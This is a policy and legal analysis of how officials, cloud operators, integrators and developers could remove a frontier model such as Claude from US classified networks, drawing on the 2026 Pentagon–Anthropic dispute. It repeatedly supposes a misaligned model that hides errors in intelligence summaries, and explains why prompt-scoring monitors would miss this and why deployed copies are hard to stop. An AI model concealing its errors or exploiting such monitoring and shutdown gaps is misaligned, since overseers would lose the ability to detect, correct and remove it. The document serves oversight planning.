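### Why other agencies cut access within days

Civilian agencies acted much faster. The General Services Administration suspended all of Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on the day of the President's post, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately." By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, and leaders at Homeland Security had told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall.

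These agencies mostly had to close accounts or block connections, which shut off Claude for their own users. They had no copy of the weights to find and delete. They also seem to have been willing to lose Claude before they had a replacement. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its employees to identify what depended on Claude and what they might use instead. The National Nuclear Security Administration went further and told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

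The Defense Department was not willing to do that. American forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, and the Department had no other model ready to take over. On March 17, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Department first had to install a different model. Michael later told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, Vincent reported.

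The Department also had little reason to hurry. The President had given it six months, Davies's second memorandum extended her first deadline by almost four weeks, and officials were still negotiating with Anthropic after the President's post. On March 4 Michael wrote to the company's chief executive that "we are very close here." Anyone in the Department who knew of the talks might reasonably have put off an expensive software change.

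Palantir's Maven stopped using Claude months before September, which suggests that the most important military systems are not the slowest to change. Perhaps Palantir could change the model once for all of Maven's users, while the operators of smaller systems each had to make their own arrangements. If so, an order to remove a model would take longest to carry out on the least-known systems.

### Would a safety shutdown take as long?

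Officials could probably remove the model in less than 195 days if they were willing to go without it. It took 195 days to replace most uses of Claude while keeping it available, and Hegseth's order required Anthropic to continue its services in the meantime. If Davies had learned in March that Claude was hiding errors in intelligence summaries, she could have issued much the same memorandum with a deadline of one day instead of 180. Staff with administrator access could then have stopped the shared services without waiting for a replacement, but they would have needed more time to reach isolated machines and delete every copy.

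The civilian agencies are better evidence of how quickly officials can cut access when they accept the disruption. They are weak evidence of how quickly anyone could shut down a model on a classified network, because their technical job was simpler and no military operations depended on the model. No public case involves an order to immediately stop using a model on a classified network.

The Defense Department's case suggests that officials might hesitate to give such an order. They had formally called Anthropic an unacceptable risk but still planned to keep its model on some of the country's most sensitive systems for months. They may not have believed what they had written, and the California court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Or they may have believed it but thought that losing Claude in the middle of a conflict would be worse. If the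 second explanation is right, officials would weigh a report of misalignment against the same loss, and a fault that appeared only sometimes might not persuade them to remove the model.

Davies reserved exemptions for mission-critical work that had no alternative to Claude. This rule makes sense when the model is being removed because of a dispute with the supplier. But if the model itself is faulty, the rule would let it keep running where a hidden error could do the most harm. Exemptions from an order given for safety reasons would need stricter conditions, such as requiring a person to check all of the model's work while the exemption lasts.

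Losing one model should now be less disruptive than it was in March, because Maven's users already have models from OpenAI and xAI. The NSPM-11 memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several developers. Having alternatives would help only if the surrounding software let users switch quickly and the replacement did not have the same fault.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The Commerce Department has no authority over other agencies' classified networks, but in June 2026 it caused a worldwide withdrawal of two frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Department required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. The Department was apparently concerned about the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order did not require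 Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not quickly separate its foreign users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) dates the order to June 12 and the models' return to July 1.

This was far quicker than the Defense Department's removal of Claude because Anthropic ran the service and could stop it centrally. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

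No public evidence shows that the order affected the US government's own deployments. An American agency that used either model through Anthropic's service could have lost it along with everyone else. A copy already on a classified network would probably have kept running, because Anthropic cannot shut it down. If Commerce ever used export controls against a misaligned model, the public could likewise lose access within days while analysts on a classified network kept using the same weights.

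## Can the cloud operator or the integrator switch the model off?

In a classified cloud region, the operator's staff can almost certainly switch the model off, and the integrator can disconnect the model from its own software. Either company may do so when the agency tells it to. Public contract terms give them much less freedom to act on their own judgment, and almost none to act just because the developer asks.

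### How the operator's staff would stop it

The operator's cleared staff have four main ways to stop a model. They can withdraw permission to use it, disable its endpoint (the network address that receives prompts), stop the servers it runs on, or delete its weights.

Withdrawing permission affects the fewest people. The model keeps running, but the service refuses requests from the blocked accounts. An agency may not need the operator's help, because cloud customers usually manage their own permissions. AWS has published a short policy that blocks every model on Bedrock, its AI model service, except the ones the customer names. An administrator can apply such a policy to a whole organization at once.

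Disabling an endpoint cuts off everyone who uses it, and who can disable it depends on the service. On SageMaker, which hosted an early classified deployment of Claude, customers normally create their own endpoints and can delete them. On Bedrock, which Anthropic lists as the way to reach Claude in AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions, AWS runs the endpoints. An agency in one of those regions can stop its own people from using Claude, but probably only AWS can cut off every agency in the region.

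Stopping the servers is cruder, since it also stops any other programs running on them. Doing so would make sense if a model working as an agent had interfered with the other controls.

Deleting the stored weights does not stop a model that is already running, because the servers have loaded the weights into memory. Staff would shut the model down first. They would also have to look for backups and for versions that customers had adapted with their own data, because the adapted versions would probably have the same fault. The AWS service terms (2026) allow for such customized models on Bedrock and bar the original developer from accessing them.

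The table compares these steps with what an integrator can do. The speeds are rough estimates based on how commercial cloud services work.

| Action | Speed | How to reverse it | Who loses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator sends requests to another model | Minutes, if an approved model is already installed | Change the setting back | Users of the integrator's software |
| Withdraw permission | Minutes | Restore the permission | The blocked accounts |
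| Disable the endpoint | Minutes | Set it up again from the stored weights | Everyone who uses that endpoint |
| Stop the servers | Minutes | Restart them | Everyone who relies on those servers, including for other programs |
| Delete the weights | Hours or days, to find every copy | Bring in a new copy and probably test it again | Everyone who relied on the deleted copies |

The operator's staff are well placed to stop a model but would struggle to notice that it needs stopping. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design for the commercial service, with limited exceptions that allow the company to store or review prompts and answers. Defense contracts also restrict a cloud company's access to government data. In the example of the model that hides its errors, the operator could see the service running normally while the summaries were wrong.

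### How the integrator would cut the model out

The integrator controls which model its software calls. It can send requests to a different model, or turn off the AI features and leave the rest of the mission system running. Analysts would then keep the maps, message feeds and databases they would lose if an authorizing official shut down the whole system.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The source had a reason to make Palantir's software sound flexible, but the claim is plausible for the switch itself. The rest of the work takes longer because staff have to remove each integration piece by piece, and a replacement has to pass security reviews before it can be installed. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine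 that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified system "takes months and months and months."

Sources familiar with the dispute gave a similar estimate in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), saying the military might need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks. Other models have since reached those networks, so Palantir could probably move Maven's users off a faulty model much faster now.

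Switching models quickly also carries a risk. The magazine noted that experienced users have learned where Claude tends to go wrong, and after a switch they may keep checking for those mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn worried that people would be slightly more likely to trust the new model too much at first.

Rerouting also protects only the users of that integrator's software. If another company's program calls the same endpoint, it will keep getting answers from the faulty model. Neither rerouting nor a full shutdown corrects what the model has already written, so summaries with hidden errors would still be in the analysts' files. The integrator may be best able to find them, if its software recorded which documents the model produced.

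### Stopping the model on the agency's order

The agency is the customer, so it can tell either company to switch the model off. But under federal procurement rules, normally only a contracting officer can change what a contractor must do. Unless the contract already provides for such orders, an authorizing official who wants the model off may have to go through the contracting officer.

The Defense Department's standard cloud clause does not settle who gives the order. It is clause 252.239-7010 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department's addition to the general procurement rules. The DFARS section *Solicitation provision and contract clause* prescribes it for contracts for information technology services, including commercial ones. Under the DFARS clause, *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), a contractor must:

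- follow the Department's security guide for cloud computing, unless the chief information officer has waived it
- leave government data alone except where the contract authorizes access
- report cyber incidents related to the service
- help deal with any classified information that ends up on a system not approved for it
- put the same clause in its subcontracts for cloud services.

The clause has no paragraph on suspending a service. It gives no official the power to order a model stopped and sets no deadline for obeying such an order.

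One of its paragraphs could hinder a removal, because it requires the contractor to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting a cyber incident, so that the Department can request them. If the Department treated the model's behavior as a cyber incident, the operator might have to keep weights that another official wanted deleted. Staff could probably meet both demands by deleting the working copies and keeping one copy offline for investigators to study.

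The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes the security guide in two parts. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) covers the operators. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which is for agencies, lists security controls for the agency to address in the contract or service agreement, so the operator's exact duties can differ from one contract to the next.

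Several organizations share the work of responding to an incident. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cloud Cyberspace Protection Guide* (2025) sets out reporting and incident procedures for the agency that owns the mission system, the teams that defend that system and the network boundary, the cloud operator, and the military headquarters responsible for the Department's network. The Department's *DTM 24-001* (2024), a temporary policy memorandum due to expire in February 2025, covered companies that do this defensive work "on behalf of the mission owner or authorizing official." The memorandum's wording suggests that the Department sees such a company as acting for the customer, not as an independent check on it.

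Contracts for particular classified services may add to these general rules. The Defense Department buys cloud services at every classification level through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a set of contracts with AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An order for classified work can contain terms that outsiders cannot read, including who may stop a model and how quickly. For those services, the answer here is an inference from the standard clause and the public guides.

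### Acting alone in an emergency

An operator may see trouble before its customer does, for example if a model working as an agent starts breaking into other customers' systems in the same region. AWS's standard customer agreement (2026) allows it to suspend a service immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else, could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, or could expose AWS to liability. AWS normally promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of a generally available service, but it makes an exception for emergencies.

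These terms would cover the agent that breaks into other systems. They are much less suited to a model that hides its errors, because the right to suspend depends on what the customer is doing, and an analyst who asks for a summary is using the service normally. AWS could argue that a bad summary might expose it to liability, but it disclaims most liability in the same agreement.

A government contract may take these rights away. The General Services Administration's clause *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023) bars a supplier from acting "unilaterally" to revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract." A supplier that thinks the agency has broken the agreement must keep performing while it pursues its claim. The clause applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the supplier's own agreement, so any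 argument by AWS that its customer agreement is part of the contract and allows suspension looks weak. AWS would have a stronger argument if the government had written a right to suspend into the main contract.

GSA wrote the clause for contracts under its own rules, so a classified cloud contract may not include it, but other government buyers probably want similar protection. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum bars companies from disabling AI systems without approval, and an agency that follows it would presumably refuse a broad right to suspend.

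In an emergency, the operator's staff would probably block the agent's account and call the agency a few minutes later. Few contracting officers would object, and the agency could have the account restored the same day. But if staff shut down a shared endpoint over a suspected fault in the model, every agency in the region could lose a tool in the middle of an operation, so staff would have good reason to ask first.

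Neither AWS's agreement nor the DFARS clause requires an operator to stop a faulty model. The clause does require the operator to report any cyber incident, which it defines as actions through computer networks that compromise a system or have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on it or its information. A concealed error might count as a cyber incident, as it might under the government's own security rules, but the operator could argue that it was only a quality problem to pass along.

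### When the developer asks for a shutdown

Developers of commercial models can often cut off access without anyone's permission. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* identifies Anthropic as the seller of Claude on the commercial version of Bedrock. Under those terms, Anthropic can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. It can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk or that a customer has broken its usage policy. AWS may end its own agreement with a customer immediately if a technology partner ends its relationship with AWS or requires AWS to change how it provides the partner's software. Commercial customers can read these terms before signing up.

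To have a model on classified systems switched off, Anthropic has to ask someone else. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported from a court filing that the company has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys a model. Anthropic may also have no direct contract with the agency for that model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defense work. Under Secretary Michael's memorandum against Anthropic refers to the company's contract "with our Prime contractor," and State Department staff were told to "strip them out as a sub," or subcontractor. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Defense Department from July 2025, worth up to $200 million, but that kind of agreement need not cover a copy the Department uses through another company's software.

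Suppose Anthropic finds the fault in the example and asks Palantir to stop the model. Palantir may break its promise to provide the agency with a working system if it stops the model without the agency's consent, but refusing may break its agreement with Anthropic, depending on the terms. Palantir's relationship with the government is worth far more to it than any one model, so it would almost certainly take the request to the agency and follow the agency's decision.

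A similar case arose in January 2026, though it concerned how the military used Claude, not a fault in the model. After the raid in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access, and Michael went to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Michael recalled thinking, "What if this software went down" during the next fight. The court record identifies no step by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. If a question could cause that much alarm, an actual request to stop would probably reach the Department's leaders very quickly, and they might suspect the developer's motives before anyone had looked at its evidence.

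A less dramatic warning could get lost on the way. Under one term in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS sends notice of a suspension to the reseller, and the reseller alone is responsible for telling the customer. If a classified contract worked the same way, a developer's warning might pass through the operator, the integrator and a program office before it reached the authorizing official, and each of them could delay or soften it.

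The current GSA clause has no exception for products withdrawn from the commercial market, so a developer that pulled a faulty model from every business in the country could withdraw it from the government only if the contract allowed it. A marked-up draft of the clause in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Commercial Supplier Agreements Coalition Comments* (2015) would have let a supplier suspend a product that was "generally withdrawn from the commercial market," which would have covered such a recall.

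### Copies on machines in the field

On a ship's server with no network connection, a service member or one of the integrator's technicians would probably have to stop the model in person. Anyone who can reach the machine can cut its power, but removing the model also requires administrator rights and finding any backups. Until the model is removed, the next crew could switch the machine back on without knowing about the shutdown order.

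AWS publishes terms for a related case, its Outposts service, which puts AWS-owned racks and servers in a customer's building. Normally only people AWS designates may move or repair the equipment, and the customer must let them in to maintain or remove it. AWS may take the equipment back if the customer breaks the terms. But the customer controls the building, the power and the network, so AWS needs the customer's cooperation to retrieve the equipment. A military contract would probably give the operator even weaker rights, since commanders would not want a contractor to remove a server during an operation.

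Research on controlling AI models after deployment describes the same problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already run, but Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself and does not cooperate. The ratings come from commercial services, so they are only indirect evidence about classified ones. Still, a military unit that has both the server and the weights can restart a model whatever the operator or the integrator wants.

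For field copies, the integrator's records may be its most useful contribution. If it installed the model on thirty ships, it may be the only company that knows which machines have a copy and which version each one runs. An agency could require it to keep those records current and to train someone at each site to delete the weights.

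## Can the developer reach a model once it is deployed?

Anthropic cannot stop or change a copy of Claude running on the Defense Department's classified networks, or see what analysts ask it. The company can influence Claude only by training each version before handing it over. OpenAI describes a closer connection to its own models on classified networks, but none of the contract clauses it has published lets it switch them off.

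Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits. The government first justified excluding the company by claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war, so both courts had to consider what a developer can do to a model after delivering it.

### What Emil Michael said Anthropic could do

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the claim in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He also warned of "drift," in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He feared that the Department would be running a "black box" with hidden biases or back doors (concealed ways around access controls). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic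 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights."

These claims assume different kinds of access. Anthropic would need a connection to the classified network, or a person inside it, to disable or alter Claude during an operation. It would have to keep feeding data to the running copy to cause drift. But it could train a hidden bias into the weights before delivery and need no access afterward.

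Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain." He later said he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits on Claude's use.

Even if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, the call would have been a request for permission. A commander who skipped it might have broken the contract, but Anthropic could not have turned Claude off in response. The California court found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Michael's memorandum called the limits an "operational veto," which confuses a right to object with an ability to stop the model. Anthropic says it proposed contract language giving up any such veto.

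### The Ramasamy declaration

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the technical claims in a declaration to the California court. He explained that once Anthropic has delivered a model, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the copy or see the Department's prompts. The copy is static, so it does not degrade on its own. Anthropic can change Claude's behavior only by delivering a new model, which goes through the usual tests first.

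If Ramasamy is right, drift of the kind Michael described cannot happen, because the weights do not change in response to what analysts type and Anthropic cannot add data to them. Users might still think a static model was getting worse. An agency that used Claude for short questions in the spring and for long, unsupervised tasks in the fall might first notice a fault in the fall, even though the weights had not changed.

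Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it has no "back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a Department system to modify or disable a running model. It also said it cannot push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to a deployed model. That wording does not rule out changes the Department knows about and approves, which in practice means a replacement model.

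Anthropic limited its claim to "existing arrangements." Remote control of a model is technically possible if the customer agrees to it. For example, the software running the model could stop unless the developer renews a digital key every month. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic has nothing like this on the Department's systems. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told agencies not to let companies disable AI systems without approval, so no developer is likely to get this kind of control.

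Ramasamy works for Anthropic, and his account helped his employer's case. But the Department and its contractors run the systems he described, so they could easily have exposed a false statement. The California court found no rebuttal, and nothing in the government's record described, "even at a high level," how a back door would work. The government also relied on Ramasamy's description of the Department's testing to support its own argument. By August it had backed away from the back-door claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

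Michael's worry about hidden biases is more plausible than his other claims. The court fairly criticized the government for not explaining in the record why testing before deployment would fail to find them, but tests can miss problems, as they did with the error-hiding model in the earlier example. The court also observed that many defense technology vendors could try to add unwanted functions to an update undetected. The risk is real, but it applies to every developer and was no reason to single out Anthropic.

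In principle, a developer could also train a model to stop working when it reads a secret phrase. This would be of little use in an emergency, because the developer would have to build it in before delivery, testing would have to miss it, and someone inside the classified network would have to agree to type the phrase.

### What Claude Gov's monitor records

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requiring users to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker real-time safeguards. According to the California court, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The monitor also cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior.

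It is unclear who reads the scores. The Department or a cloud operator presumably could, and a sudden rise might lead someone to investigate. But the monitor scores prompts, so it is probably better at catching people who misuse the model than a model that misbehaves. For example, if Claude is asked to summarize forty reports and hides a mistake in its summary, the prompt's score would not reflect the mistake because the request itself is harmless.

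Developers can find it much harder to learn of problems on a classified network than in ordinary government use. Anthropic learned of Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If Claude Gov started refusing prompts on a secret network, Anthropic would have to wait for someone with access to tell it. An analyst would notice a refusal and might complain, but people who could report a hidden error might never notice it.

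### The D.C. Circuit's question

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Department's exclusion of Anthropic while the case went on. It also ordered both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models' functioning before or after delivering the models or updates to the Department. The judges already seemed to think that updates mattered, since they noted in the same order that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. They also noted that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses the company considers harmful.

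Anthropic replied on April 22 that "as a practical matter" it can influence how Claude operates in the Department's uses only before deployment. It argued that the government can still test any aspect of the model's behavior before accepting it.

Michael gave a different answer in a new declaration, listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before delivery and ways it could "continue to affect" them afterward. Anthropic's brief suggests that his examples of later influence included Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company answered that only the Department could give those engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would work under the Department's oversight.

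Anthropic has no access of its own to a deployed model, though the Department could let some Anthropic employees in. An Anthropic engineer with an administrator account could stop the model, just as one of the cloud operator's staff could, but the Department could close that account at any time.

The courts reached different results but did not really disagree about whether Anthropic can reach a model that is already deployed. In August the California court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" back-door access to deployed models. In September the D.C. Circuit's majority upheld the exclusion under a different statute, and it focused on training when it addressed the kill switch. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny. *Federal court says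 US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design." Anthropic could do this without any link to a classified network, because it does its design work before delivery.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. A rehearing could change the legal result, but probably not the finding that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed copy.

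### Influence through training and new versions

Training lets a developer influence a deployed model without a connection to it, because the results of training are in the weights. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution," a set of written principles that include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The judges wrote that restrictions built into Claude have more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

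A restriction trained into the model keeps working on a secret network without Anthropic present, but it makes the model decline particular tasks and does not shut it down. Anthropic also cannot add a restriction to a copy it has already delivered. If its researchers discover after delivery that Claude hides errors on long tasks, they can train the next version to refuse such tasks or, better, to do them honestly, but the delivered copy will keep accepting them.

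A developer also cannot rely on earlier training to contain a misaligned model, because misalignment means that the training did not fully work. For example, a model that hides errors has probably already been trained to be honest.

Control over new versions gives the developer some bargaining power. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. This is a reasonable worry for a military that expects regular improvements. If Anthropic refused to supply the next Claude, or supplied one that declined more military work, the Department would have to keep an aging model or switch to a competitor's.

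But withholding the next version does little to help a developer stop a faulty model, because the old copy keeps running. It could even make matters worse, since the new version may be the only fix. Anthropic would want the Department to install the replacement as soon as possible, but the Department would decide how long to test it and what to do with the old copy in the meantime.

### OpenAI's closer connection

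OpenAI announced its cloud-only classified agreement at about the time the Department broke with Anthropic. If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company's safety stack and security-cleared engineers give it a presence around the running model that Anthropic lacks.

OpenAI's published clauses give it no right to stop the model, but the safety stack might give it some practical ability to do so. A classifier that can block one dangerous answer could presumably block every answer, effectively shutting the model down. OpenAI's staff could make that change themselves only if they control the necessary accounts and settings inside the classified cloud, and OpenAI's description leaves unclear whether they do. If they made the change without the Department's consent, they would be doing what the President told agencies in June to prevent.

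The table compares the two companies' positions. OpenAI's column relies mainly on its own description.

| What the developer might do | Anthropic, with Claude Gov | OpenAI, with its cloud models |
|---|---|---|
| Train limits into the model before delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Run safety checks around the running model | No | Yes |
| Have staff with clearances work on the deployment | Only if the Department gives them access | Yes, though their exact access is unclear |
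| See how the model behaves in use | No | Probably to some extent, through its checks and staff |
| Change the running copy's weights | No | Unclear |
| Shut the model down | No | No published right, but perhaps some practical ability |

According to the California court, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information published. Amodei knows a great deal about how such safeguards work, but he was writing about a competitor that had just won a deal as his own company lost one. His remark is a good reason to want more detail about the safety stack, but it isn't evidence that the stack does nothing.

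It is also uncertain how widely the arrangement applies, and knowing who developed a model isn't enough to tell who monitors it. OpenAI's own checks may cover the models that Maven's users were trying in September, or Palantir and the cloud operator may run those models much as they ran Claude.

OpenAI could have trouble investigating a fault even with cleared engineers working on the deployment. Suppose one of them notices that a summary of secret reports leaves out a mistake the model made. The engineer can't send the summary to colleagues without clearances, who may be best able to explain the fault. The engineer would have to describe it in unclassified terms or reproduce it with invented documents. That would slow the investigation, but OpenAI would at least know about the fault.

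### What is known about Google and xAI

Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published a comparable account of its access to models on classified networks. The Department's May announcement of its classified agreements did not describe what each developer could see or control.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would probably have refused to give Google or xAI a right to stop a model on their own judgment. In January 2026 he ordered that every Department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." That term limits a developer's say over what the Department does with a model, though it would not by itself prevent the developer from monitoring the model for faults. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Department. The California court treated her account of the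 meeting as undisputed.

Google might be able in practice to disable its Gemini models where its own staff run the classified servers, but those staff would be acting as the cloud operator and would normally need the agency's instruction. If xAI only hands over Grok's weights, as Anthropic did with Claude's, it has no more control over the running copy than Anthropic does.

### What a developer can know from outside

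A developer without access cannot stop its model or observe whether it misbehaves on the classified network. Because the deployed weights do not change, Anthropic can still study the same version in its own laboratory without seeing any classified documents. If that version hides errors on long tasks there, the deployed copy has the same weakness.

Anthropic would not know how much the fault mattered in practice. The fault might appear only when the model works for hours with little supervision, and the analysts might use the model just for short summaries. Or the integrator's software might give the model tools and instructions that make the fault much more common than in the laboratory. Anthropic could not count the bad summaries or tell which decisions had relied on them. If it asked for a shutdown, it also could not check that anyone had carried it out.

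The Department could give Anthropic much of this information without a permanent connection. Anthropic could write test questions from unclassified material, and the Department's staff could run them on the deployed model, with the integrator's software in place, and send back the results. The Department could also let a few cleared Anthropic engineers examine real cases under supervision.

Otherwise, Anthropic depends on what its customers choose to report. The company told the California court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This is good evidence that they found Claude useful, but much weaker evidence that Claude was not hiding errors, because users who missed a flaw in a summary would have been just as pleased with it.

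## Does contract or property law let a developer compel removal?

A developer almost certainly cannot use contract or property law to make a US agency stop running its model or delete the weights unless the contract already gives it that right, and perhaps not even then. If it sues, it can usually recover money at most, and it may have no claim even to that if it is reporting a fault in its own product. Its prospects are somewhat better against a private company involved, such as the integrator, because ordinary courts can give orders to private companies.

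### The government can end the contract, but the developer cannot

When an agency buys a commercial product or service, the contract normally includes clause 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide procurement rules. The clause lets the government end all or part of the contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government then pays for the work done so far and the reasonable costs of stopping. The contractor has no matching right, so if the developer in the earlier example reports that its model hides errors, only a contracting officer can end the contract, and can do so that day.

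Ending the contract does not remove the model, because someone still has to delete the weights and the contract may not require it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft AI clause from March, would have required the company to delete the government's data at the end of a contract, but it did not require the government to delete the company's model.

A party usually gets out of a contract by showing that the other side broke it, but a developer that reports misalignment is reporting a problem with its own model. Clause 52.212-4 includes a warranty that the contractor's product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, so the agency may have a claim against its contractor and could ask for a replacement. The developer can also offer a replacement, but it can't make the agency install it or give up the old copy.

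The developer would have a claim if the agency broke a limit in the contract, for example by using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but the developer would normally have to keep working during the dispute. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces this duty to 41 U.S.C. 7103(g), which allows agencies to impose it, and to FAR clause 52.233-1, which requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is over. Trope thinks a company that stopped work would probably be in material breach. It would also get a bad performance report, which agencies consult when they award new contracts. Paragraph (w) of GSA's version of the commercial clause, 552.212-4, adds the same ban on unilateral suspension that limits cloud operators.

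The duty to keep working does not cover every claim. The usual version of clause 52.233-1 applies it only to claims "arising under" the contract, meaning claims that another clause provides for. If no clause gives a remedy for breaking a usage limit, a claim about it may merely "relate to" the contract, and the contractor might then be free to stop work over a serious breach. When continued work is vital to national security, the Defense Department may use an alternate version that covers both kinds of claim.

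The gap would matter most to a company that runs its model as a service, because a developer that has already handed over a copy can't stop that copy by stopping work.

A developer may find it easier to wait for the contract to end than to compel removal. More than 3,000 Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage that later grew into the Maven software. Google did not cancel the contract and, in Trope's view, probably had no right to. It declined to seek follow-on work but still won other defense contracts over the next three years. Licenses can expire too. OpenAI's services agreement, which a government reseller carries, runs for a term stated on the order form. But if researchers find a fault in the sixth month of a two-year contract, a developer that waits would leave the model making hidden errors for another eighteen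 months.

These clause numbers could still change, because the government is rewriting the FAR. Agencies have been applying new text through temporary deviations. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that formal rulemaking has begun with four proposed rules, which cover subjects including contract terminations. GSA's March draft still called its commercial clause 552.212-4. A final rule may reword the termination clause, but it is unlikely to remove the government's right to end a contract.

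### Other transaction agreements and subcontracts

The Defense Department's best-known AI deals are other transaction agreements, a type of research and prototype agreement that Congress exempted from most procurement rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's clauses on termination and disputes therefore apply only if the parties write them in. OpenAI's $200 million deal, for example, is a "prototype, other transaction agreement," according to a Department announcement in the contract database HigherGov.

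The parties normally write their own terms instead. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, for example, has a section on modifications, disputes, termination and assignment. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a right to end such an agreement, or for a promise that the agency will delete a version the developer has found unsafe.

But the exemption from procurement rules does not give courts new powers over the government. A court would probably treat an other transaction agreement with the United States as a contract, and a developer that sued over a broken promise would still be asking for money.

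If the developer is a subcontractor to an integrator that holds the agency contract, the developer has no contract with the government and can't sue it for breach. The integrator could bring a claim on the developer's behalf, but it would be reluctant to sue a major customer.

A developer that supplies its model through Palantir has a contract with a private company. Sovereign immunity does not protect Palantir, and a judge can order it to keep its promises. Suppose Anthropic's agreement with Palantir let Anthropic withdraw any version of Claude that it found to be hiding errors. If Palantir refused to comply, Anthropic could ask a judge to order Palantir to stop sending requests to that version. This is probably the best route to a court order under contract law, but Palantir may never have accepted such a term.

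A developer's request for a court order against Palantir could also fail. The judge must weigh the public interest, and the government would join the case to explain which operations relied on the model. Palantir might not be allowed to change the system without the agency's consent, and a judge would hesitate to order it to try. Even if Palantir stopped using the model, other companies' programs could go on using the same copy.

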